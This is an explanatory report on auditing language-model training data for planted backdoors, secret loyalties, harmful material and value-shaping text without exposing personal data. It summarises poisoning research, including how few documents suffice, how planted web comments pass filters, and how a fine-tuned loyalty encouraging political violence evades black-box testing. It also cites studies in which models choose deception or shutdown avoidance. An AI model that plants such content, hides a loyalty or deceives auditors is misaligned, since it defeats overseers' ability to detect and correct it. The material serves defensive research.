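# Can outsiders audit AI training data for planted or harmful content without breaching privacy?

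## What would an outside audit of training data check, and whose privacy is at stake?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on a corpus of text and other data, from web pages to written example conversations. The corpus supplies the model's information and shapes much of its behaviour. The companies that train the most capable models do not let outsiders inspect their training corpora, partly because they contain personal data. National statistical offices also hold personal data, in census returns and survey answers, and since the 1970s they have developed methods for letting outsiders analyse confidential records without exposing the people in them. Whether those methods could be used to audit a training corpus depends on what the corpus contains, what the auditor is looking for, and who would be exposed.

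### What a corpus contains

Developers train a model in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large, general collection of text. Some developers then add a middle stage that uses more carefully chosen documents. The later, smaller stages, called post-training, shape how the model behaves, using material such as example conversations, people's ratings of answers, and tasks that a program scores.

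The clearest public breakdown of training data comes from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which released most of its pretraining data along with the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Four of the six trained on 22 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, more than 100,000 years to read. The team started from a mix of about 37 per cent web text, 25 per cent computer code and coding problems, 13 per cent mathematical reasoning and 16 per cent model-written text meant to display habits such as planning. The rest was instructions and text in languages other than English. For the middle and later stages of training, the team assembled another 106 million documents and task records, totalling 1.17 trillion tokens.

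Close to half of the pretraining text, about 10 trillion tokens, is synthetic text generated by other models. The team did not verify most of this text. It did not compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. An auditor of such a corpus would often be the first to check a document's content.

Other recent corpora are similar in size. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on more than 30 trillion tokens, drawn from a pool of about 27 trillion unique tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70 per cent of which came from a single public collection by the chip maker NVIDIA. When developers borrow this much, a flaw in one shared collection can reach many models. Because the shared collections are public, anyone can also examine a good part of some corpora without asking permission.

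The leading commercial developers give far less detail. EU law obliges them to publish a summary of training content, and the official form asks only for a size bracket. Both OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, give the top bracket for text, "more than 10 trillion", which would fit a corpus of 11 trillion tokens or of 100 trillion. The types of source are much the same at the two companies:

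- Web pages, from the companies' own crawlers and from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. One Common Crawl data set, as The Stack reported, held 400 terabytes of compressed data from 38.3 million domains.
- Private collections from other companies, some of them under licence. Anthropic also uses physical texts that it has acquired.
- Conversations with users. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT and Codex sessions, subject to privacy settings; Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions whose users have allowed it or have sent feedback.
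- Material that people produce for the purpose, such as examples of office work by experienced professionals (OpenAI) and preference data (Anthropic).
- Synthetic text. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated it.

An outsider can download Common Crawl but cannot tell from these summaries which pages passed a company's filters. Outsiders cannot access the private collections, the conversations or the commissioned examples at all.

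### What an auditor would look for

Poisoning means deliberately placing material in a training corpus so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The culprit might be a stranger who publishes web pages for crawlers to find, a supplier of example conversations, or an employee. Often the aim is to plant a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word, phrase or situation, called a backdoor trigger, switches it on. For example, a coding model might write sound programs until a request contains a certain project name, and then insert a security hole. A more ambitious attacker might plant a secret loyalty, so that the model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group. Very little planted text can be enough, which makes it hard to find.

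Harmful and illegal material is a more familiar target. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case of LAION-5B, a public set of five billion captioned images whose users included the makers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Its publishers withdrew it in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version the following August. Developers screen for such content. OpenAI's summary lists keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Anthropic's mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Neither summary gives an error rate, which an audit could supply.

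Value-shaping content is text that shifts a model's opinions, loyalties or dispositions, whether or not anyone planted it. Thousands of pages that praise one government would count, as would example conversations in which the assistant always defers to a particular company. An auditor may find nothing wrong with any single document, because each can be lawful and unremarkable even when the collection as a whole favours one side. The auditor would therefore have to measure the content across many documents and judge what balance to expect.

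### Who is asking, and why developers refuse

The outsiders with a claim to inspect training data include regulators, evaluators under contract to the developer, academics, parties to lawsuits, and the general public, including journalists. The law firm Pinsent Masons, discussing the EU summaries, mentions copyright holders, people asserting data protection rights, consumers and researchers. Their needs differ. An author may only want to know whether her novel is in the corpus, while someone searching for a backdoor trigger needs either the documents themselves or a very good tool for searching them.

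Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and data sets, distinguishes several degrees of openness in its *AI Data Transparency Remarks for NAIAC Panel*. Developers can provide written documentation, measurements that summarise a data set in numbers, interactive visualisations that let outsiders ask their own questions, or direct access to the data itself. The EU summaries are a thin form of documentation. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project found 80 of them and complained that they were vague. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) gives their purpose as transparency and the exercise of rights, especially in copyright and data protection, rather than auditing. Courts can extract facts that no summary contains, but only on the matter in dispute. The Decoder's *Google uses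 publisher content to train AI despite opt-outs* reports that a hearing in Washington revealed that publishers had withdrawn 80 billion tokens from Google DeepMind's training data, while Google's search division could still use their content.

Developers have three main grounds for refusing an audit: trade secrets, security and privacy. A good data mix is commercially valuable. To choose among three candidate mixes, the K2 Team trained 33 small models on each, then found that the mix it expected to do best at full size had the worst scores in its own tests of medium-sized models. A rival who could see the chosen mix could skip all that work. The European Commission partly accepts this argument. Its *General FAQ* explains that the summary form demands different levels of detail for different sources to protect trade secrets. The think tank Open Future (2024) objects that trade secrecy should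 not be a "blanket justification" where outsiders have legitimate reasons to know. Trade secrecy is also a better argument against publishing the data than against showing it to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

The security argument is that malicious people could misuse a copy of the corpus. They could find passwords and dangerous instructions that the filters missed, and anyone who wanted to poison the training data could study which kinds of text get through.

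Privacy is the objection that a confidentiality agreement addresses least well, because the people whose data is involved are not parties to it. Anthropic acknowledges on its privacy pages that training data may have "incidentally captured" personal data, and it commits to separating the chats it trains on from the user's ID. But the chats still contain whatever the user typed, which may include a name, an employer or an illness.

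### The people in the data

Two large studies of public data give some idea of how much personal information gets into a corpus. Hong and colleagues examined DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images that its curators collected through Common Crawl and released in 2023. People have downloaded the DataComp sets more than two million times. The curators took precautions, including software that blurs faces by default.

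The audit team downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million items, 0.1 per cent of the dataset. It extracted the text visible in the images, ran that text and the captions through Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal information, and added keyword searches. It then checked the matches by eye, which mattered because Presidio had flagged many random strings of digits as identity or account numbers. The team found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

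The team estimated totals for two kinds of material. A keyword search for résumés and cover letters found 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed legible documents that were not obvious fakes. The researchers looked for the applicants online and accepted a match only if a public profile or news item shared the name and at least three further details. They confirmed 168, which implies that the full set contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of people whom a stranger can find. For faces, they ran a second detection program on 100,000 random images and inspected those in which the curators' software had found nobody. They found human faces in 854, which implies 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces across CommonPool. Most of these faces are very small, so the figure overstates how many people a viewer could recognise. In other respects the estimates are low, because the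 text searches were in English and could not find résumés that didn't match the keywords.

The second study covers all kinds of data, not just captioned images. Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked passwords, scanned every public data set on Hugging Face. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) counted 187 million files and 221,303 different working credentials, spread over 6,003 data sets. The company has a product to sell, but its test was strict, because a credential counted only if the service it belonged to still accepted it. The working credentials included 8,557 keys to Google cloud projects, 8,594 database logins, and 223 tokens that could rewrite software on the code-sharing site GitHub. Many of the databases looked like tutorial exercises and held almost nothing, but one credential gave access to 393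 gigabytes of personal information on what Ayrey estimates to be 3.7 per cent of the world's population.

One of the leaks began when someone working on a Brazilian lending company's code pasted it, including a live Amazon cloud key, into a chatbot. The exchange ended up in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and about 18 copies of it spread to other data sets.

Most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers, and few of them know that their details are in a corpus. They include job applicants and the referees, fathers and children whose details the applicants wrote down. Synthetic text may also put people at risk, because details from the original documents could carry over. The K2 Team generated much of its synthetic text from real web documents, and made office tasks out of 1.3 million PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files found in public code repositories.

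### How statistical agencies handle confidential records

*An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), guidance from the British civil service's Government Analysis Function, defines a disclosure as someone learning from released data something they did not already know about another person or organisation. Removing names does not prevent this. For example, if one table counts the children aged 0 to 4 in a village and another counts those aged 0 to 5, subtracting the first count from the second gives the number of five-year-olds, and there may be only one. Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods for keeping this risk acceptably low while still publishing something useful.

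*21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (Abowd and Hawes, 2023), from the US Census Bureau, describes a trade-off between privacy, accuracy and the quantity of statistics published. An agency can safely publish a few accurate figures or many blurred ones, but publishing many accurate figures will eventually reveal individual records. The Bureau tested this with a reconstruction attack on its own 2010 census tables, combining many published totals to work out individual records. The rebuilt records were perfect for more than 65 per cent of census blocks.

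Agencies have four tools that might also work on a training corpus, including synthetic data and remote query servers. Agencies use "synthetic data" to mean artificial records generated from a statistical model of the real ones. Researchers can write their analysis using the artificial records, and the agency can then rerun it on the real ones. A remote query server runs an outsider's question or code on the confidential data and sends back only the result. The outsider never sees a record, but could reconstruct one from enough answers.

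Graded access gives more detailed data to more trusted readers. In Britain, anyone can use heavily protected teaching files, people who sign a licence agreeing not to identify anyone can use more detailed data, and Approved Researchers can work with records that disclose personal information. Differential privacy adds random noise to results to put a mathematical limit on how much one protected unit's data can change the probability of any released result. The privacy budget, ε, sets that limit, and a smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection.

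### Averages and rare items

Agencies built these tools for structured records of known people. Each line in a census file describes one person in fixed fields. The agency can delete the name, count how many others share the same age and occupation, and merge categories until nobody stands out. A training corpus has no such fields and no list of everyone in it. One web page may mention a dozen people, and the same person may appear on thousands of pages. Detection software is only a rough substitute for such a list. In the CommonPool sample, Presidio flagged 3.3 million items as having a name in the image text, but an unknown share of these were false alarms.

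Users of official statistics mostly want averages and totals, which a sample can estimate well, but an auditor may be looking for rare items, which a sample can easily miss. Hong and colleagues could estimate how common unblurred faces were from 100,000 images because nearly one image in a hundred had one. If a planted text occurs *n* times in a corpus and the auditor draws a random fraction *f* of the documents, the chance of catching at least one copy is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 100 copies and a sample of 0.1 per cent, as large a share as the CommonPool audit used, the chance is 9.5 per cent, and the auditor would still have to recognise the text as planted.

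Searching the whole corpus removes the sampling problem but requires knowing what to search for. The K2 Team searched its training data for copies of the test questions it uses to grade its models, and had counted 88,625 documents removed as a result. In 35 of the 37 data sets with any match, such documents made up 0.01 per cent or less. The team had the exact questions, but it notes that its search would have missed a paraphrase or a translation. Ayrey's scan had a similar advantage, because credentials follow known formats and a login attempt shows whether they are real. A search for backdoor triggers lacks that advantage, because a trigger can be any phrase.

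Checking for value-shaping content is closest to the work statistical agencies already do, since a slant spread over millions of pages is a kind of average. For the other targets, what the auditor needs conflicts with privacy. Under the British guidance, unique or rare records are a source of disclosure risk, and statisticians should combine or suppress table cells that count only one or two people. An auditor may need an answer such as "two documents contain this phrase", which is the sort of result those rules are meant to withhold.

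## How little planted text is enough, and how well can it hide?

Recent experiments suggest that a few hundred planted documents can be enough to poison a model, and that their number matters much more than their share of the training corpus. Earlier poisoning research assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, often 0.1 per cent. In a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, that would be 22 billion tokens, more than most attackers could hope to plant.

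### A few hundred documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and their corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each corpus to plant a simple backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes the model produce gibberish. They measured success by perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is. If the trigger raised the score by more than 50, the text was noticeably worse.

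The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. In the largest corpus, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the total.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small data set. In one test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the trigger was meant to make the model answer in German. Between 50 and 90 planted examples were enough for a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the data set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

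These were simple, low-stakes backdoors. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Earlier researchers had found that behaviour harder to plant than gibberish. K2-Horizon's corpus is about 85 times larger than the largest one in the study.

Backdoors can also fade with further training. Souly and colleagues found that a language-switching backdoor weakened slowly when they kept training the poisoned model on clean text. The rate varied between runs for reasons they could not identify. Training on examples that directly contradicted the backdoor (German questions with English answers) worked much faster. It cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in an open model, and a hundred such examples cut it to below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a developer would need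 to know what the backdoor does before preparing those examples.

The study did not include realistic post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found that pretraining poison can survive a full, clean post-training sequence in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that the surviving effect is stronger in the larger models. With 2,500 planted documents in 100 billion tokens, however, only a weak effect remained, on 1.4 per cent of prompts in a single run. The figure of 250 is therefore good evidence that very small amounts can work, but auditors could not use it as a threshold for every backdoor.

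### Getting into the corpus

Planted text has no effect unless it reaches the training corpus, and developers discard most of what they crawl. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text that a stranger adds to a web page's comments would reach the corpus. They used stored copies of pages to avoid harming real sites.

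The team examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. It then replaced those comments with its own. Of the replacements, 71.9 per cent survived the step that reduces a page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Multiplied together, these rates mean that 0.13 per cent of crawled pages would carry a planted comment into the corpus, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. At that rate, an attacker picking pages at random would need to try about 190,000 to get 250 into the corpus.

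Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time, so the filters did little to separate planted comments from real ones. One likely reason is that the filters score whole pages, so a short comment passes or fails with the article above it. The team found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the stored pages, which suggests that automated advertising would not work for an attacker. The 0.13 per cent figure is a rough guide, because it rests on one set of filters and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. Some sites may also have defences against automated posting that a stored page does not show.

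To test how such text affects a model, Graf and colleagues then trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on corpora that contained short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When these passages made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of test comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a model trained on clean data. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, shrank this gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model kept more of the effect, with its gap falling from 18.6 points to 7.4.

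Post-training removed more of the poison in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained more. One team planted a mild preference, and the other planted a specific action tied to a trigger. All the models were also small by current standards. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting what would happen in a leading commercial model.

### Text that shapes values

Praise for Citroën is a mild example of value-shaping content. It has no trigger and breaks no rule, and many satisfied drivers write the same thing on their own. An auditor can say what would count as finding a backdoor, but value-shaping content is harder to define because all text shapes a model to some degree.

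In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied one kind of value-shaping content, text about AI. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, that differed only in the text about AI systems in their training data. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training. The team wrote synthetic documents to match the first set of questions but not the second.

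| Training corpus | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text in which AIs behave badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text in which AIs behave well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect and the bad examples a small one, and only the effect of the good examples carried over to new questions. Their benefit also lasted through post-training. When the team told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

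The result for the bad examples should worry an auditor more. After post-training, the model trained on them was *less* misaligned than the ordinary one, so an auditor who read those examples could have wrongly predicted a worse model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. However, bad examples introduced late in training did leave a lasting increase in misalignment. An auditor may therefore need to know the order of the training data as well as its contents.

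The experiment is limited because two-option questions are a crude measure of values, the team trained each variant only once, and its post-training was simpler than a commercial developer's. Still, it shows that ordinary-looking text can substantially change a model's dispositions. It also shows that intent is a poor test, because the researchers planted the beneficial documents as deliberately as the harmful ones. An auditor who objected to every deliberate attempt to shape values would also have to object to a developer adding similar beneficial text as a safety measure.

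### Signals with nothing to read

In some cases the text may give no clue at all. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts a 2025 study in which Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data, an effect now known as subliminal learning. They told one model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, trained on those numbers, chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way.

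Gisler and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a certain animal and then to paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects. They discarded any paraphrase that a second model judged unfaithful. Training a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11. The effect was weak for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls. The effect for dolphins was nearly as strong when the original sentences insulted dolphins.

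There is good reason to doubt that this matters much in pretraining. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models whose weights are public. The effect appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged, but it vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. One model that had acquired a bias towards wolves mentioned them in about 50 per cent of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training, and in about 13 per cent when there were no opening instructions. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the team could not check whether the same explanation applies to the results on its models.

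When the effect does occur, it is hard to trace to its source. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested methods that estimate how much each training example pushed a model towards a given behaviour. In one model with a planted preference for dogs, the 30 per cent of examples that the best method ranked highest were enough to produce the whole effect. The method worked less well for elephants in the same model, and in another model its rankings of whole examples were close to useless for two of the three animals. The most reliable alternative was to compare the data with the output of models that had been given other preferences, which is hard without knowing what kind of trait to look for.

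### From easy to hard

The things an auditor might look for can be put in rough order, starting with the easiest to recognise:

1. Known illegal files. Hash-matching finds these without anyone having to look at them, but it misses new material.
2. Known strings, such as a phrase from an earlier attack. Searching for them is practical even in a very large corpus, but broad searches return too much. The word list that Tice and colleagues used to find text about AI flagged 9.3 per cent of their pretraining data.
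3. Unknown triggers. The auditor can only look for text that seems out of place. The gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted is fairly conspicuous, but the web contains a lot of garbled text, and other backdoors need not involve gibberish.
4. Slanted but ordinary text, which shows up only across many documents.
5. Signals spread over data that looks harmless. Reading does not help, and the auditor would need to know which model wrote the data and to run experiments on it.

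The first two searches expose very little personal information. A developer could run them on an outsider's behalf and report only the number of matches. Privacy and auditing conflict most when the trigger is unknown, because someone has to examine each suspicious document individually.

### Why a sample is not enough

Suppose a corpus has 260 billion tokens, like the largest in the study by Souly and colleagues, divided into 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. Of these documents, 250 are planted. If an auditor draws one million documents at random, or 1 in 260, the chance of catching at least one planted document is about 1 − (1 − 1/260)²⁵⁰, or 62 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the auditor needs to draw about 3.1 million documents.

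Commercial corpora are far larger. With 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each (15 trillion tokens in total), the auditor would need about 180 million documents.

| Documents sampled | Chance of catching at least one of 250: corpus of 260 million | Corpus of 15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 62% | 1.7% |
| 3.1 million | 95% | 5% |
| 180 million | almost 100% | 95% |

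Even then, the auditor has to spot the planted text. The sample of 3.1 million documents would contain about three planted ones on average, and a person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need almost 18 years to read it all. The auditor would have to use a machine, and a machine that can read 180 million documents can probably read the rest of the training data too.

Finding one planted document does not remove the others either. In the experiments, the attack failed with 100 planted documents, so an auditor would have to find 150 out of 250 to reach that level, which would require a random sample of 60 per cent of the corpus. If the auditor recognises the trigger in the first document, searching for it elsewhere is much quicker, but that search must also cover the whole corpus.

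An auditor who knew where to look could sample fewer pages. If all the planted text were in web comments, and pages with comments made up 3.4 per cent of the smaller corpus, a sample of about 105,000 such pages would give the same 95 per cent chance. But the auditor would have to know which pages had comments, and an attacker could plant text elsewhere.

Post-training data is easier to check because there is less of it. If 90 of 100,000 examples are bad, a random sample of about 3,300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and a small team could read that many. A random sample also works for a slant like the one in the AI experiment. If 1 per cent of documents carry it, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten. Showing outsiders only a small random sample would protect most of the people in the data, but an audit for a backdoor planted in pretraining has to scan the whole corpus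 because a small sample would probably miss it.

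## Does reading the data find what testing the model misses?

Testing the finished model would avoid most of the privacy problem, because the auditor would question the model without seeing its training data. It would also be less work than scanning a whole corpus. The case for data access therefore depends on whether testing misses things that reading the data would reveal. One recent experiment tried both on the same planted behaviour.

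### Questioning a model with a secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty in the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned each one on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In some, a user with extreme views wants to help a particular politician, and the assistant encourages violence or sabotage. In the rest, the assistant refuses because the user either is not extreme or supports someone else.

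The refusals kept the behaviour narrow. In new conversations that met both conditions, all three models encouraged the user about 70 per cent of the time. They did so at most 2.5 per cent of the time when the user was not extreme, and at most 1 per cent when the politician was different.

The researchers then looked for the loyalty with black-box tests, in which the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Their five techniques included asking the model whom it served, writing the first words of a confession for it to complete, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge, and the researchers checked every apparent success by hand.

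| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, plus what kind of user sets off the behaviour | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, plus which politician this one favours | 0 to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

The zeros come from 3,150 answers by seven models, four of which the researchers had trained for other parts of the study. At a fifth level, the auditor knew everything and only had to confirm it. Even then, the same techniques revealed the loyalty in 18 per cent of answers, compared with 4 to 8 per cent when the researchers put other politicians' names into the questions.

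Petri, an automated auditor that uses one AI model to hold long test conversations with another, did little better. It never set off the behaviour at the first three levels. With full information, it succeeded in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations before anyone had planted a loyalty in it, so testing can also raise false alarms.

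An auditor who did not know the politician's name could test a list of public figures. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 conversations for each combination of person and situation. Testing 1,000 public figures in 50 situations would take a million conversations, and the search would still fail if the lists left out the right person or situation.

### Reading the training conversations

To test whether reading the data would reveal more than questioning the models, the researchers trained three more models on mixtures of poisoned conversations and ordinary chatbot conversations. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, to rate how concerning each one was as training data, from 1 to 5. The instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians, so this monitor had less information than any of the auditors who questioned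 the models.

| Poison in the mixture | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The monitor found poison in all three mixtures. When the researchers questioned the three models trained on those mixtures, no technique succeeded more than once in 30 answers, even with the politician's name.

These counts are so small that one different rating would have turned the last result into none out of two. The monitor probably also missed many poisoned conversations, since 100 conversations from the first mixture should include 12 or 13 and it gave only five the top rating. The poison was also easy to recognise because it showed an assistant urging people towards political violence. Someone who wanted a model to give one company slightly better advice than its rivals would not need to write anything so alarming.

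The share of poisoned data was also far higher than an attacker could expect to achieve in pretraining. In a corpus of 260 million documents, 250 planted ones make up about 0.0001 per cent. Even the least poisoned of the three mixtures had more than 30,000 times that share. A few per cent is more plausible in post-training, where a single supplier might provide a large part of a small data set.

A secret loyalty may leave more evidence in the training data than a simple backdoor. When the researchers used the same set-up to plant a fixed trigger phrase that made the model declare its love for the politician, the trigger worked every time with fewer than 900 examples. The secret loyalty needed the full file of about 60,000 examples to reach 70 per cent, although an attacker with better examples might need fewer.

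However, checks on the data need to be paired with audits of the finished model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found poison that survived eleven data-level defences.

### The argument over access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued before this experiment that auditors need more than a model's answers. At the start of 2024, most outside audits of the leading commercial models were black-box, meaning that auditors could only query the model and see its outputs. According to the paper, a model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses are unreliable for finding backdoors. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

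They recommended two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors study the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer made the model, including its training data. The data can help auditors investigate poisoning, trace a fault to its source and choose better tests. With the secret loyalty, for example, one poisoned conversation would have given the auditor both the politician's name and the kind of user to imitate in a test.

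*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any audit because it works on any type of model and shows how the system behaves. The two positions are compatible, since reading the data can show that someone planted something, but only testing the finished model can show whether it had an effect. White-box tests might also reduce the need to read personal data. Lamerton and Roger think such tests may succeed where questioning the model failed, but they did not try any.

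### Matching fingerprints in LAION-5B

Outsiders have been able to examine some corpora because the publishers released them. The best-known case is the audit that led to the withdrawal of the image collection LAION-5B in 2023. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) relied mainly on hash-matching against child protection organisations' lists of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash, or file fingerprint, changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. But a perceptual hash stays similar when someone resizes or compresses the picture.

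LAION-5B contains links and captions rather than the images themselves. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel described how his team at the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it:

1. The team started with the images that LAION's own software had scored as most likely to be sexually explicit.
2. It sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched each image and compared its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images.
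3. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who had legal permission to view such material, checked the matches.
4. The team looked for images similar to the confirmed ones. This gave it hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
5. A classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn searched for abuse images that were not on any list, and the Canadian centre checked the likeliest ones.
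6. The team also compared the exact hashes stored in the data set with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

Stanford Internet Observatory researchers found more than 3,200 suspected child abuse images in AI training data, as PBS reported, and outside organisations verified about 1,000. The researchers did not view any abuse images, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The verified images made up roughly one in 5.8 million images in the dataset, which is rarer than 250 planted documents in 260 million. Hash-matching could find them because someone had already catalogued them.

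PhotoDNA accepted about five queries a second by default, so checking all 5.8 billion links would have taken 37 years. About 30 per cent of the links the team tried no longer worked.

LAION (2024), the non-profit that published the collection, later ran a more complete check. It already had exact hashes of the images, calculated to stop attackers from swapping the pictures behind the links. It compared these with 16.2 million hashes from child protection organisations and a list from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. LAION calls this an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what his team had found. LAION's bound covers only exact copies of known images, so the collection could also have contained altered copies or images that nobody has catalogued.

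Publishing the cleaned version created a disclosure problem that statistical offices also face. If LAION had deleted only the links to suspected abuse images, anyone could have found those links by comparing the old and new versions. LAION also removed tens of millions of other links so that a comparison would not show which ones were suspect.

### Searching trillions of words

Auditors can search text with fast search engines, such as the one *Infini-gram* (2024) describes, which covers several public corpora. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the occurrences of a phrase are next to one another in this list, so a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. This takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens, the size of the largest corpora listed in infini-gram's *API Endpoint*. Most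 searches finish in a fraction of a second.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that needs less storage, with an index less than half the size of the text. The service described in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* covers seven monthly Common Crawl collections, from January to July 2025, totaling 18.5 billion documents, including repeats. Anyone who suspects a phrase is a trigger can therefore check whether it appeared in some of the raw material that commercial developers use, but not whether it passed their filters.

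*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) works in the other direction, from a model's answer back to the training data. It is built for the Olmo models, whose training data is published in full by their developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It finds the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows up to ten documents containing each. It searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds. If a model unexpectedly recommended a certain company, an auditor could use OLMoTrace to look for pages with the same wording.

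Ai2 has continued to develop these resources. The programmer Simon Willison tried OLMoTrace in November 2025 as part of the newly released Olmo 3. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how outside researchers used the data to estimate which documents had shaped a model's answers about people's beliefs and emotions.

Exact search is easy to evade. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with renamed variables and other identifiers. Each new name broke the match, so on passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival tool at ranking the true source. And as Liu and colleagues point out, a match doesn't prove that the document caused the model's answer.

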